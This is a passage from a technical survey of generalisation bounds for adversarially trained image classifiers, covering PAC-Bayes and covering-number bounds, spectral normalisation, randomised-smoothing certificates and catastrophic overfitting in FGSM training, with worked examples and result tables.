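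The O omits a constant factor, and Φ is the spectral complexity. Each ratio in Φ lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix, and is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix stretches vectors appreciably. The term with M arises because the best ξ depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not depend on them. The proof therefore derives a bound for every combination of spectral norms on a grid, assuming that each layer's norm is within a factor M of the geometric mean of all the layers' norms.

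Neyshabur's group proved this bound for ReLU networks, and Farnia and colleagues extended it to any 1-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0. Its values are far too large to guarantee anything. For VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, Xiao and colleagues later computed a value of 1.34 × 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, where the measured gap between ordinary training and test accuracy was 9.21%.

### How new weights move the attack

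Noise in the weights affects an attacked network in two ways. The network processes the same image differently, and the attack also returns a different image. If δ is the perturbation for w and δ′ the one for w + u, the scores change by at most

(change at x + δ′ due to the new weights) + P·‖δ′ − δ‖₂

The first part is the earlier inequality with B + ε in place of B. The second part depends on the attack's expansiveness, which is how much its output changes when the weights change slightly.

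For an ℓ2 budget, FGM returns εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With ε = 0.5, if noise in the weights changes g from (1, 0) to (1, 0.001), the perturbation moves by 0.0005. The same change to a gradient of (0.001, 0) turns it by 45 degrees and moves the perturbation by 0.38. Normalising a very short gradient can therefore turn a negligible change in the weights into a large change in the attack.

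To rule this out, Farnia and colleagues assume that the gradient is never shorter than some constant κ > 0. They then prove that

‖δ′ − δ‖₂ ≤ (2ε/κ)·‖g′ − g‖₂

The bound has a short proof, even without the factor of 2, because projection onto a ball is non-expansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points. If a gradient g has norm at least κ, its projection onto the ball of radius κ is κg/‖g‖₂, and FGM's perturbation is ε/κ times that projection.

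The proof must also limit how much the gradient changes. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the activation function at every layer, so this slope must change gradually. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and a tiny amount of noise can switch a unit on or off. The attack theorems therefore exclude ReLU but cover tanh and ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. In the experiments, AlexNet gave similar results with ReLU and with ELU.

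### The FGM theorem

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- No input has an ℓ2 length above B.
- The activation satisfies σ(0) = 0, and both σ and its derivative are 1-Lipschitz. The training loss, as a function of the scores, and its first derivative are 1-Lipschitz too.
- The attack is FGM with an ℓ2 budget of ε.
- The input gradient of the loss is at least κ long at every point within ε of any possible input, for every label and every network in the class.

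With probability at least 1 − η, every network in the class then satisfies

FGM error on new data ≤ FGM margin loss at γ on training data + O(√(((B + ε)²d²h·ln(dh)·Φ_FGM + d·ln(dn·ln M/η)) / (γ²n)))

Φ_FGM = Φ · (1 + εΛ/κ)²

Λ = P · (‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂ + … + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂⋯‖W_d‖₂)

(In restating this theorem, Xiao and colleagues apply it to ReLU networks and leave out the square on the attack factor.)

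Λ bounds how fast the input gradient can change as the input moves, so it also bounds the curvature of the loss. The error of the linear approximation behind FGM, as a share of the linear gain, is at most εΛ/(2κ), which is half the term that the attack adds inside the brackets. The FGM bound is therefore close to the ordinary one only when the loss is nearly linear across every budget set, and in that case FGM is also a good approximation to the worst attack.

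### PGD and the threshold

In PGD, the original and the noisy network compute their gradients at different images from the second step onwards, so a small early difference can grow. For K steps of size α, Farnia and colleagues give

Φ_PGD = Φ · (1 + (αΛ/κ)(1 + q + q² + … + q^{K−1}))², with q = 2αΛ/κ

The rest of the bound is the same as for FGM, except that K also appears inside the last logarithm.

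If q is below 1, the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − q) however many steps the attack takes, but if q is above 1, the sum grows roughly by a factor of q with every step. The threshold q = 1 is at Λ = κ/(2α).

For a three-layer network with ε = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and ten attack steps of size 0.1, setting every spectral norm to 1 gives P = 1 and Λ = 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3. Setting every norm to ½ gives P = ⅛ and Λ = ⅛ × (½ + ¼ + ⅛) ≈ 0.109.

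| | All norms 1 | All norms ½ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curvature limit Λ | 3 | 0.109 |
| Attack factor for FGM | 256 | 2.4 |
| q | 6 | 0.22 |
| Attack factor for PGD | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 |

Halving the norms divides Λ by about 27, so q drops from well above the threshold to well below it. With three equal norms, the threshold is about 0.69. The PGD factor can be smaller than the FGM factor because each PGD step has length 0.1, while FGM takes a single step of length 0.5.

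The value κ = 0.1 in the favourable column is a strong requirement on the network. The loss is 1-Lipschitz, so its input gradient can never be longer than P, which is 0.125 when all norms are ½. The gradient would therefore have to be at least 80% of its maximum length everywhere near the data. Smaller norms also shrink the margins. If a network's scores all shrink by a factor of eight, γ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the training margin loss unchanged. This cancels the fall in P², so the remaining benefit comes from the attack factor.

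The proof of the PGD formula also leaves out a term. Each PGD step starts from the previous step's perturbation, so any distance between the two runs carries over, but the published induction includes only the distance that the latest step adds. For example, suppose the loss is linear in the input and the noise turns its gradient by a small angle. The two runs then move in slightly different directions. Until they reach the edge of the perturbation budget, they are ten times as far apart after ten steps as after one, but the published lemma gives the same bound for one step and for ten.

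With the missing distance restored, the growth per step is 1 + q instead of q, and the attack factor becomes

((1 + (1 + q)^K) / 2)²

In the example, this is about 2 × 10¹⁶ when all norms are 1, and about 17 rather than 1.3 when all norms are ½. The threshold disappears because the factor now grows with every step for any positive q. The factor still has a limit if the steps get shorter as their number rises. If Kα stays at 1, as in the example, the factor for norms of ½ never exceeds about 25.

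Even by the published formula, q was above the threshold for the networks in the experiments. The best PGD-trained AlexNet had a spectral norm of 1.60 in each of its two convolutional layers, and the attack took 15 steps of about 0.33. Since κ cannot exceed P, these two layers alone make q at least 2.7 and the attack factor at least 6 × 10¹².

Farnia and colleagues proved a third bound for Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), an attack introduced by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. WRM maximises the loss minus a penalty, (c/2)‖δ‖₂², with no fixed limit on the size of δ. If c is greater than Λ, this problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent can find. The perturbation is then the loss gradient at the perturbed point divided by c. A short gradient therefore gives a short perturbation, so the bound needs no κ and has 1/(c − Λ) where the FGM bound has ε/κ.

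### Do gradients stay longer than κ?

To support the κ assumption, Farnia and colleagues plotted histograms of gradient lengths for AlexNets they had trained on CIFAR-10 with limited spectral norms, and concluded that the assumption seems to hold. But the horizontal axes start at zero, and the paper reports no minimum length. κ has to be a lower limit for every point, so if a single image had a gradient of length 0.001, κ could be at most 0.001, and one image among 50,000 would be invisible in a histogram.

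The histograms also cover only the training images. The theorem requires long gradients at every point within ε of any possible image, for every label and every network in the class, not just the trained one.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, commonly produces small gradients. If a network gives the correct class probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has norm at most √2·(1 − p)·P. At p = 0.999 and P = 1, this limit is 0.0014. With κ this small, the FGM factor in the three-layer example would rise from 256 to about 1.1 million. Training pushes p towards 1, so the bound tends to get worse as the network fits its training data better.

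Limiting the spectral norms restricts how confident a network can be, but not by enough to remove the problem. The CIFAR-10 images in these experiments had an average length of about 49, so a network with P = 1 could still separate two class scores by up to 69. With two classes, a difference of 7 is enough to give a probability of 0.999.

The assumption also rules out any local maximum or minimum of the loss in the interior of a budget set, since the gradient there is zero. PGD searches the budget set for maxima of the loss, and if it finds one in the interior, no positive κ satisfies the assumption.

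Xiao and colleagues criticised the assumption as strong and hard to verify, and noted that the bound goes to infinity as κ goes to zero. Later proofs avoided κ by tracking the worst-case margin instead of the perturbation that an attack returns.

### Spectral normalisation

The bounds are vacuous, but they give a reason to control the spectral norms, since P and Λ both depend on them. Spectral normalisation does this during training by rescaling the weight matrices. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) had introduced it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilise the training of the discriminator, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

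Farnia and colleagues set an upper limit β and replace each W by

W / max(1, ‖W‖₂/β)

This method leaves a matrix unchanged if its norm is already below β, whereas the earlier method forced every norm to a fixed value. Farnia and colleagues found that the looser rule made training faster.

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel of weights across the image, so the same pixel contributes to several outputs. Normalising the kernel therefore does not limit how much the whole operation stretches its input. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel whose nine entries are all ⅓ has length 1 as a vector, but applied to a uniformly grey image it triples every value away from the border.

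The whole operation is also a matrix, but a huge one. With 64 output channels, a convolution that keeps the size of a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a matrix with about 200 million entries. Power iteration finds its spectral norm without building it:

1. Start with a random array u that has the shape of the layer's input.
2. Apply the convolution to u and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
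3. Apply the transposed convolution to v, rescale the result to length 1, and make it the new u.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then estimate the spectral norm as the dot product of v with the convolution of u.

Each round multiplies u by WᵀW, which stretches u most along the direction that W stretches most. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 1, one round increases the first component ninefold relative to the second. Deep-learning libraries include the transposed convolution, and it can use the layer's stride and padding, which affect the norm. The weights change little between training updates, so the method keeps u and runs only one round per update.

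Farnia and colleagues compared normalising the full convolution with normalising the kernel, as Miyato's group had done. They trained AlexNet against PGD on CIFAR-10 with β = 1.6. Under kernel normalisation, the true spectral norms of the two convolutional layers reached 7.72 and 7.45, and the network fitted the attacked training images perfectly but had 55% accuracy on attacked validation images. With the full convolution normalised, both norms ended at 1.60, and accuracy was 92% on attacked training images and 60% on attacked validation images.

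Normalisation adds little time compared with the time PGD takes. It lengthened ordinary AlexNet training by 24% but PGD training by 5%. For ResNet, the increases were 73% and 10%.

Adversarial training may itself act as a related penalty. A review published by NeurIPS (2020) describes a proof about a form of PGD training that penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. According to the proof, this training is equivalent to a data-dependent penalty on an operator norm, which generalises the spectral norm. Spectral normalisation, by contrast, limits how much each layer stretches its input in every direction, including directions that don't occur in the data.

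### The experiments

The main experiment had 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, each with and without spectral normalisation. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 512 units to AlexNet, Inception and ResNet, and the training methods were ordinary training, FGM, PGD and WRM. For ℓ2 attacks, the attack budget ε was 5% of the average ℓ2 norm of the training images, or 2.44 on CIFAR-10. The pixel values did not run from 0 to 1, so this figure is not comparable with the budget of 0.5 common on that scale. The experiment also included ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.1 on some CIFAR-10 networks, but the theorems do not cover these attacks.

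Test accuracy rose in 31 combinations, stayed the same to two decimal places in 11, and never fell. The absence of any fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because β was chosen for each combination on a validation set of 500 images, and the options included no normalisation, which was chosen in three cases. The size of the gains is more convincing. All 14 FGM and PGD combinations on CIFAR-10 improved, by between 5 and 13 points. In ordinary training, only 4 of 10 combinations improved, by at most 5 points.

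The table gives accuracy under the attack used in training, before and after adding normalisation. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, FGM ℓ2 | 98% → 93% | 54% → 63% | 44 → 30 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, PGD ℓ2 | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% | 49 → 30 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10, PGD ℓ∞ | 98% → 62% | 48% → 56% | 50 → 6 |
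| ResNet, CIFAR-10, PGD ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% | 50 → 45 |
| AlexNet, SVHN, FGM ℓ2 | 97% → 95% | 76% → 83% | 21 → 12 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST, FGM ℓ2 | 88% → 100% | 88% → 96% | 0 → 4 |

For AlexNet, the results look as the theory would suggest, with the network fitting the attacked training images slightly less well and generalising better. For Inception, the gap shrinks mostly because training accuracy drops by 36 points. The single-layer network on MNIST had no gap before normalisation. Normalisation raised both its training and test accuracy and widened the gap, so it must have helped there by making training easier, which the generalisation bounds do not address.

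The FGM figures need a further caution, since FGM-trained networks can collapse under PGD.

Networks without any regularisation are an easy baseline to beat. Farnia and colleagues therefore also compared spectral normalisation with three common methods, again using AlexNet with PGD training on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 48% |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% |
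| Batch normalisation | 100% | 54% |
| Weight decay | 84% | 55% |
| Spectral normalisation | 92% | 60% |

Spectral normalisation performed best, but it classified only 25 more of the 500 validation images correctly than weight decay did. The comparison also reports only one strength for weight decay and one rate for dropout, whereas spectral normalisation's β was the best of several values on the same validation set. Tuning weight decay and dropout more carefully might have narrowed the gap.

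Farnia and colleagues also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network could still learn them, and training against FGM, PGD or WRM only slightly delayed this. Random labels do not help predict the labels of new images, so a network that can memorise them under attack can have a very large robust generalisation gap. Adversarial training alone therefore does not restrict a network enough to guarantee a small gap. With spectral normalisation and a well-chosen β, AlexNet struggled to fit the random labels, while its test accuracy on the true labels was at least as good as before.

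Normalisation also tightened the bounds, by a factor of about 100 for ordinary training and about 100,000 for FGM and PGD. The larger improvement under attack is consistent with the formulas, where the attack factor raises the spectral norms to further powers. The bounds remain uninformative. Even the value Xiao and colleagues found for VGG-19 with ordinary training would exceed 13,000 after being divided by 100,000.

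## Bounds against every perturbation in the budget, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 theorems for FGM and PGD each assume that the attacker uses that particular method. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) calls this a strong assumption, because a real attacker can use any method. A bound on the adversarial error avoids this assumption by covering every attack within the budget.

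Generalisation bounds that hold against every perturbation in the budget existed for linear classifiers by 2018, because the worst perturbation for these classifiers has a formula. Deep networks have no such formula, and a bound for them as tight as the ordinary, non-adversarial one did not appear until 2023.

### The worst input moves with the weights

Most proofs for unattacked networks work through the layers in order. They fix the training images, bound how varied the first layer's outputs on those images can be, treat these outputs as the inputs to the second layer, and so on. Under attack, the images are not fixed, because the worst perturbation depends on every layer. In a five-layer network, for example, the worst input for the first four layers is generally not the worst input for all five. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* identifies this mismatch as the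 reason the layer-by-layer argument fails.

PAC-Bayes proofs have a related difficulty, because the noise they add to the weights can move the worst perturbation as far as the budget set allows. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and a perturbation z between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the network a margin of 1 + wz. Changing w slightly, from 0.01 to −0.01, moves the worst perturbation from −0.5 to +0.5, the full width of the budget set, but the worst margin is 0.995 in both cases.

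### Covering numbers and the factors they left

In 2022 two groups used covering numbers to bound the adversarial loss of deep networks. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in a class is close to at least one of them on the training data. Smaller covering numbers give a smaller Rademacher complexity.

Mustafa and colleagues replaced the set of perturbations in the budget with a finite grid. If the loss changes at a limited rate as the perturbation changes, the highest loss on a fine enough grid is close to the true maximum. Each training image becomes many images, one for each grid point. These images no longer depend on the weights, so known covering bounds for unattacked networks apply to them.

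With ten values for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the grid has 10³⁰⁷² points per image. The covering bounds grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 84 when every grid point counts as an image, compared with 3.3 for the original 50,000. The attack therefore adds a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension of the perturbation set. The method applies to rotations as well as norm balls, and the factor is small for rotations because they have a single parameter.

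*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* takes a different approach and covers the weights. It selects a finite set of networks such that every allowed network has a neighbour with similar weights in each layer. It then compares the adversarial losses of the two neighbours at one shared input, which it calls an intermediate adversarial example. If Mᵢ is the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer i, the result is

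adversarial Rademacher complexity ≤ O((B + ε)·h·√(d·ln d)·M₁M₂⋯M_d / √n)

A comparable bound for unattacked networks lacks the factor h·√(ln d). The width h appears in the adversarial bound because the number of matrices needed to cover a layer grows exponentially with the number of weights in it. The precise adversarial bound contains the square root of the total number of weights, so it has the same weakness as other bounds that count parameters.

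The same paper proves a lower bound proportional to (B + ε)·M₁M₂⋯M_d/√n for a particular activation function and dataset. Any bound that covers all such cases must therefore include both the norms and the budget. Whether the width and depth factors are necessary remained open.

### The worst margin is stable

Xiao and colleagues avoided the moving input in 2023 by tracking the lowest margin in the budget set, and not the place where it occurs. For two classes i and j, let

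m_w(z) = f_w(z)ᵢ − f_w(z)ⱼ

be the margin of i over j at an input z, and let the robust margin be

r_w(x) = min over z in B₂(x, ε) of m_w(z)

Their lemma concerns two sets of weights, w and v. Suppose that at every input z the ordinary margins satisfy

|m_w(z) − m_v(z)| ≤ A·‖z‖₂

for some number A that does not depend on z. Then the robust margins satisfy

|r_w(x) − r_v(x)| ≤ A·(‖x‖₂ + ε)

For the proof, let z_w and z_v be the worst inputs for the two networks, and suppose that r_w(x) is the larger robust margin. The point z_v lies in the budget set, so the margin of w there is at least its minimum r_w(x). Therefore

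r_w(x) − r_v(x) ≤ m_w(z_v) − m_v(z_v) ≤ A·‖z_v‖₂ ≤ A·(‖x‖₂ + ε)

The last step holds because z_v is within ε of x. If r_v(x) is larger, the same argument works with z_w. Each case compares both networks at the same input, so the argument doesn't use the distance between z_w and z_v.

The lemma requires no minimum gradient length, unlike the 2018 theorems, and it allows ReLU units. But it does not hold for FGM, because the first inequality requires r_w(x) to be the true minimum. A guarantee against every attack can therefore be easier to prove than one against a single weak attack. For example, suppose an image's margin is 0.9 at the left edge of the budget set, 0.2 at the right edge and nearly flat in the middle. If the slope in the middle is slightly positive, FGM steps left, where the margin is 0.9. A tiny change in the weights can make the slope slightly negative, and FGM then steps right,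 where the margin is 0.2. The margin under FGM falls by 0.7, while the true minimum barely changes.

### From the lemma to a bound

The ordinary proof already limits how much the weight noise U₁, …, U_d changes the scores at an unperturbed input. A margin is the difference of two scores, so it changes by at most twice as much. With P again the product of the spectral norms, the lemma then shows that the noise changes a robust margin by at most

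2e·(B + ε)·P·(‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_d‖₂/‖W_d‖₂)

Xiao and colleagues also had to change the step that turns a statement about noisy networks into one about the trained network. The earlier version required the scores to be stable, but only to show that the margins are stable. The same argument therefore works if, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every robust margin by less than γ/2.

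The rest follows the ordinary proof. The noise has to be smaller by a factor of B/(B + ε), which multiplies the KL divergence by (B + ε)²/B². ReLU networks allow one further simplification. Multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing another by it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the proof can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm. With probability at least 1 − η, every ReLU network with d layers of at most h units then satisfies

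adversarial error on new data ≤ adversarial margin loss at γ on training data + O(√(((B + ε)²d²h·ln(dh)·Φ + ln(dn/η)) / (γ²n)))

Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary bound for the same networks. For an image with an ℓ2 norm of 28 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack increases the main term by about 2%. Under the 2018 theorem for FGM, the attack increased that term sixteenfold in the three-layer example with every spectral norm equal to 1.

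The argument works for any set of allowed alterations if B + ε is replaced by D, the length of the longest altered image. The complexity term therefore depends little on the attacker's power. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, no CIFAR-10 image is longer than √3072, or about 55.4, whatever the budget. Even if an attacker could replace an image with one from another class, the complexity term would not exceed its value at that length, but no network could keep the training loss low.

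For residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output, ‖Wᵢ‖₂ + 1 replaces ‖Wᵢ‖₂ in the product. With 19 layers, each with spectral norm 1, this raises the squared product from 1 to about 2.7 × 10¹¹.

### Do larger weights explain the gap?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier bounds came only from the mathematics and do not explain poor robust generalisation. Their theorem shows that adversarial error can be bounded without those terms. But the conclusion goes too far for FGM, whose attack-specific loss can jump when the weights barely change. Generalisation gaps can also have different causes even when their upper bounds have the same form.

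Their explanation is that adversarial training produces weights with a larger spectral complexity Φ relative to the margin. They trained VGG-19 networks on three datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap, ordinary training | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Ordinary bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust gap, adversarial training | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
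| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The bound and the gap are both larger for adversarial training on every dataset, but how closely their increases match depends on whether the gap's increase is measured as a difference or a ratio. Adversarial training multiplies the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, 45 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100. The gap rises by 9, 42 and 55 percentage points respectively, but as a ratio it rises most on MNIST (8.6 times) and least on CIFAR-100 (3.3 times). Three datasets are too few to establish how well the bound tracks the gap, especially since they also differ in difficulty.

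A comparison within a single network is more telling. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports these error rates for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and PGD as the attack:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
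| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

Adversarial training widens the gap on clean images by about 16 points, and larger weights could account for that. The last two rows describe the same network, yet the gap is almost 33 points larger on attacked images than on clean ones. Φ is the same in both rows, so it cannot explain this difference. The attack lengthens a typical image by only about 6%. Smaller margins under attack may contribute, since γ is in the denominator of the bound.

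Across the 88 models trained for the same paper, products of Frobenius norms were consistently larger after adversarial training. This is a correlation, and the paper suggests it may arise because networks with small weights cannot fit attacked training images. If so, the difficulty of the task would cause both the large weights and part of the gap.

Adding weight decay is a more direct test because it deliberately changes the weights. It lowered both the norm product and the robust gap in adversarial training. But stronger weight decay also raised the training error, which shrinks the gap even if the error on new images doesn't fall. At a coefficient of 0.009, training and test error were both 90%, the same as random guessing, so the gap was zero.

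Spectral normalisation gives cleaner evidence. In 2018 experiments by Farnia and colleagues, it raised a PGD-trained ResNet's accuracy on attacked test images by six points without lowering its training accuracy. Limiting the norms therefore seems to help, although most of the network's generalisation gap remained.

### What it would take to use the bound

The robust bound of 5.97 × 10¹⁰ for CIFAR-10 is vacuous. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, so reducing it to 1 with the same weights and margin would require about 2 × 10²⁶ images. Xiao and colleagues name the vacuous bound as their main limitation and point out that norm-based bounds for unattacked networks share this problem.

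The training term is a second obstacle. It is the share of training images whose margin is at most γ at some point in their budget set, and PGD can only bound this share from below. Using the VGG-19 network's PGD training error of 0.02% in the theorem would therefore not give a valid guarantee. Evaluating the right-hand side would require certifying a margin above γ throughout the budget set of each training image counted as correct.

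### Bounds below 1

Bounding a weaker quantity is one way around both obstacles. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) drew perturbations at random from a distribution chosen for each example. They bounded the probability that at least one of several draws makes a weighted vote of classifiers misclassify the example, and obtained non-vacuous bounds on two-class tasks. Every draw lies inside the budget set, so this probability never exceeds the adversarial error. More draws bring it closer to that error, but even when it is low, the draws may have missed a perturbation that causes a misclassification.

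*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) bounds the adversarial error itself. The same group published a fuller version in 2024, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*. Exact certification methods do not scale to large networks, and faster, conservative ones reject many robust inputs. The group therefore used randomised smoothing, which certifies a modified classifier.

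A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Let p be the probability that the network predicts that class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than s·q(p) can change the smoothed prediction, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and q(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With s = 0.25, certifying a budget of 0.5 requires q(p) to be at least 2, so the network must predict the same class on at least 97.7% of noisy copies.

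A computer can then estimate the training term. An image counts as an error unless the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and the certificate covers the whole budget, so this certified error is never below the adversarial error. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the final bound also allows for sampling error.

To make the complexity term small, the group gave up on guarantees for fixed weights. Their network draws its weights from a Gaussian distribution Q for each prediction, and PAC-Bayes theorems apply to such a network directly. If Q₀ is the prior, centred on the weights at the start of training, then

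average adversarial error on new data ≤ the largest p with kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/η)) / n

where q is the certified error on the training data and kl(q, p) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. If q is 0.30, n is 50,000 and the KL term is about 2,500, the right-hand side is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.45.

The bound contains no product of spectral norms, because the proof doesn't need to convert a result about noisy weights into one about fixed weights. It contains the inverse of the weight noise's standard deviation instead. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that the bound is small mainly because it averages over random weights. However, random weights tend to raise the adversarial error, as the group proved for a linear model, and the group relies on the input noise to offset this.

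The method gave the first non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks under ℓ2 attacks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Non-vacuous here means below 1, which on a ten-class task is a weaker requirement than beating a classifier that always gives the same answer. The guarantee covers a network with random weights and noisy inputs, so it does not apply to an ordinary PGD-trained network. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) obtains non-trivial PAC-Bayes certificates in the simpler setting of linear models.

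### A penalty on correlated weights

Second-order statistics optimisation, a 2022 training method, penalises correlations between a network's weights. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave it a new theoretical basis by extending the 2023 theorem to correlated weight noise. Their bound adds a term −ln det C for each layer, where C is the correlation matrix of that layer's noise. It also grows with the spectral norms of two matrices that describe correlations between rows and between columns. They conclude that reducing these correlations during training should improve robustness.

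The theorem does not prove that correlated weights harm robustness. The noise is a device of the proof, and it can be chosen to be independent for every network. Independent noise also gives the tightest bound, because the determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1 and reaches 1 only when nothing is correlated, which is also when the two spectral norms are smallest. The new bound is therefore no tighter than the 2023 one, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

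Several approximations also separate the penalty used in training from the theorem. Jin and colleagues replace the determinant and spectral norms with the sum of the squared entries of C. They estimate C from the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, keep only the part of this estimate that depends on the activations entering a layer, and compute it only for the last layer. The experiments therefore test the penalty and provide little evidence about the bound.

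They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, varying the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty strength | Training accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD | Gap (points) | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
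| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At a strength of 0.1, the penalty improves accuracy under PGD by 2.3 points and under AutoAttack by 1.2. At 0.3, the PGD gap is smallest and accuracy under PGD is still above the baseline, but accuracy under AutoAttack is below it. Someone who chose the strength by the PGD gap alone would therefore get a network that is less robust than one trained without the penalty.

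The penalty lengthened each pass through the data by about 19%, from 309 to 368 seconds. It also helped some stronger methods, including TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.7% to 54.1%. When TRADES also perturbed the weights during training, the added penalty lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%. For a network trained with a million synthetic images, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%.

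## Two kinds of overfitting in adversarial training, studied from 2020

Norm-based bounds describe the trained network but not the course of its training. In early 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter described two ways in which longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. In robust overfitting, the error on attacked test images rises slowly for dozens of epochs while the error on attacked training images keeps falling.

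### From label leaking to random starts

Label leaking was an early symptom of the first kind of overfitting. The ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM images (86–89%) than on clean ones (76.6%). When single-step attacks that did not use the true label replaced FGSM, accuracy was 72–73% on adversarial images and 77.3% on clean ones. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with any attack that uses the true label.

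Hidden labels may not fully explain this pattern, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same pattern for attacks that never used the true label. The paper attributes it to single-step training, after which a small step in the attack direction can lower the loss. A network can then do well on FGSM images simply because FGSM no longer works as an attack.

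Most researchers had dismissed FGSM training by the time Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with a small change. Each perturbation starts at a random point in the ℓ∞ box, takes one sign step of size α, and is then clipped to the box. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Minutes |
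|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM from the original image, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and his co-authors concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the 45.8% that Mądry's group reported in 2017, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test attack. In the closer comparison above, PGD training is 4.6 points ahead and takes almost six times as long.

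Wong and colleagues confirmed the robustness of small MNIST networks without relying on a test attack. They used mixed-integer programming, which accounts for every allowed perturbation, to compute the exact adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, even on the training images, while the network stayed accurate under FGSM. A five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images per epoch could detect this. When the training attack started from the original image, stopping at that point gave a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 71%.

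Wong and colleagues suspected that the perturbations in the failed versions lacked variety. FGSM from the original image raises or lowers each pixel value by exactly ε, or leaves it unchanged, so a network may learn to resist only those changes. Consistent with this, when they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the damaging perturbations tended to lie further inside the box than those for a robust network.

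### When the loss stops being locally linear

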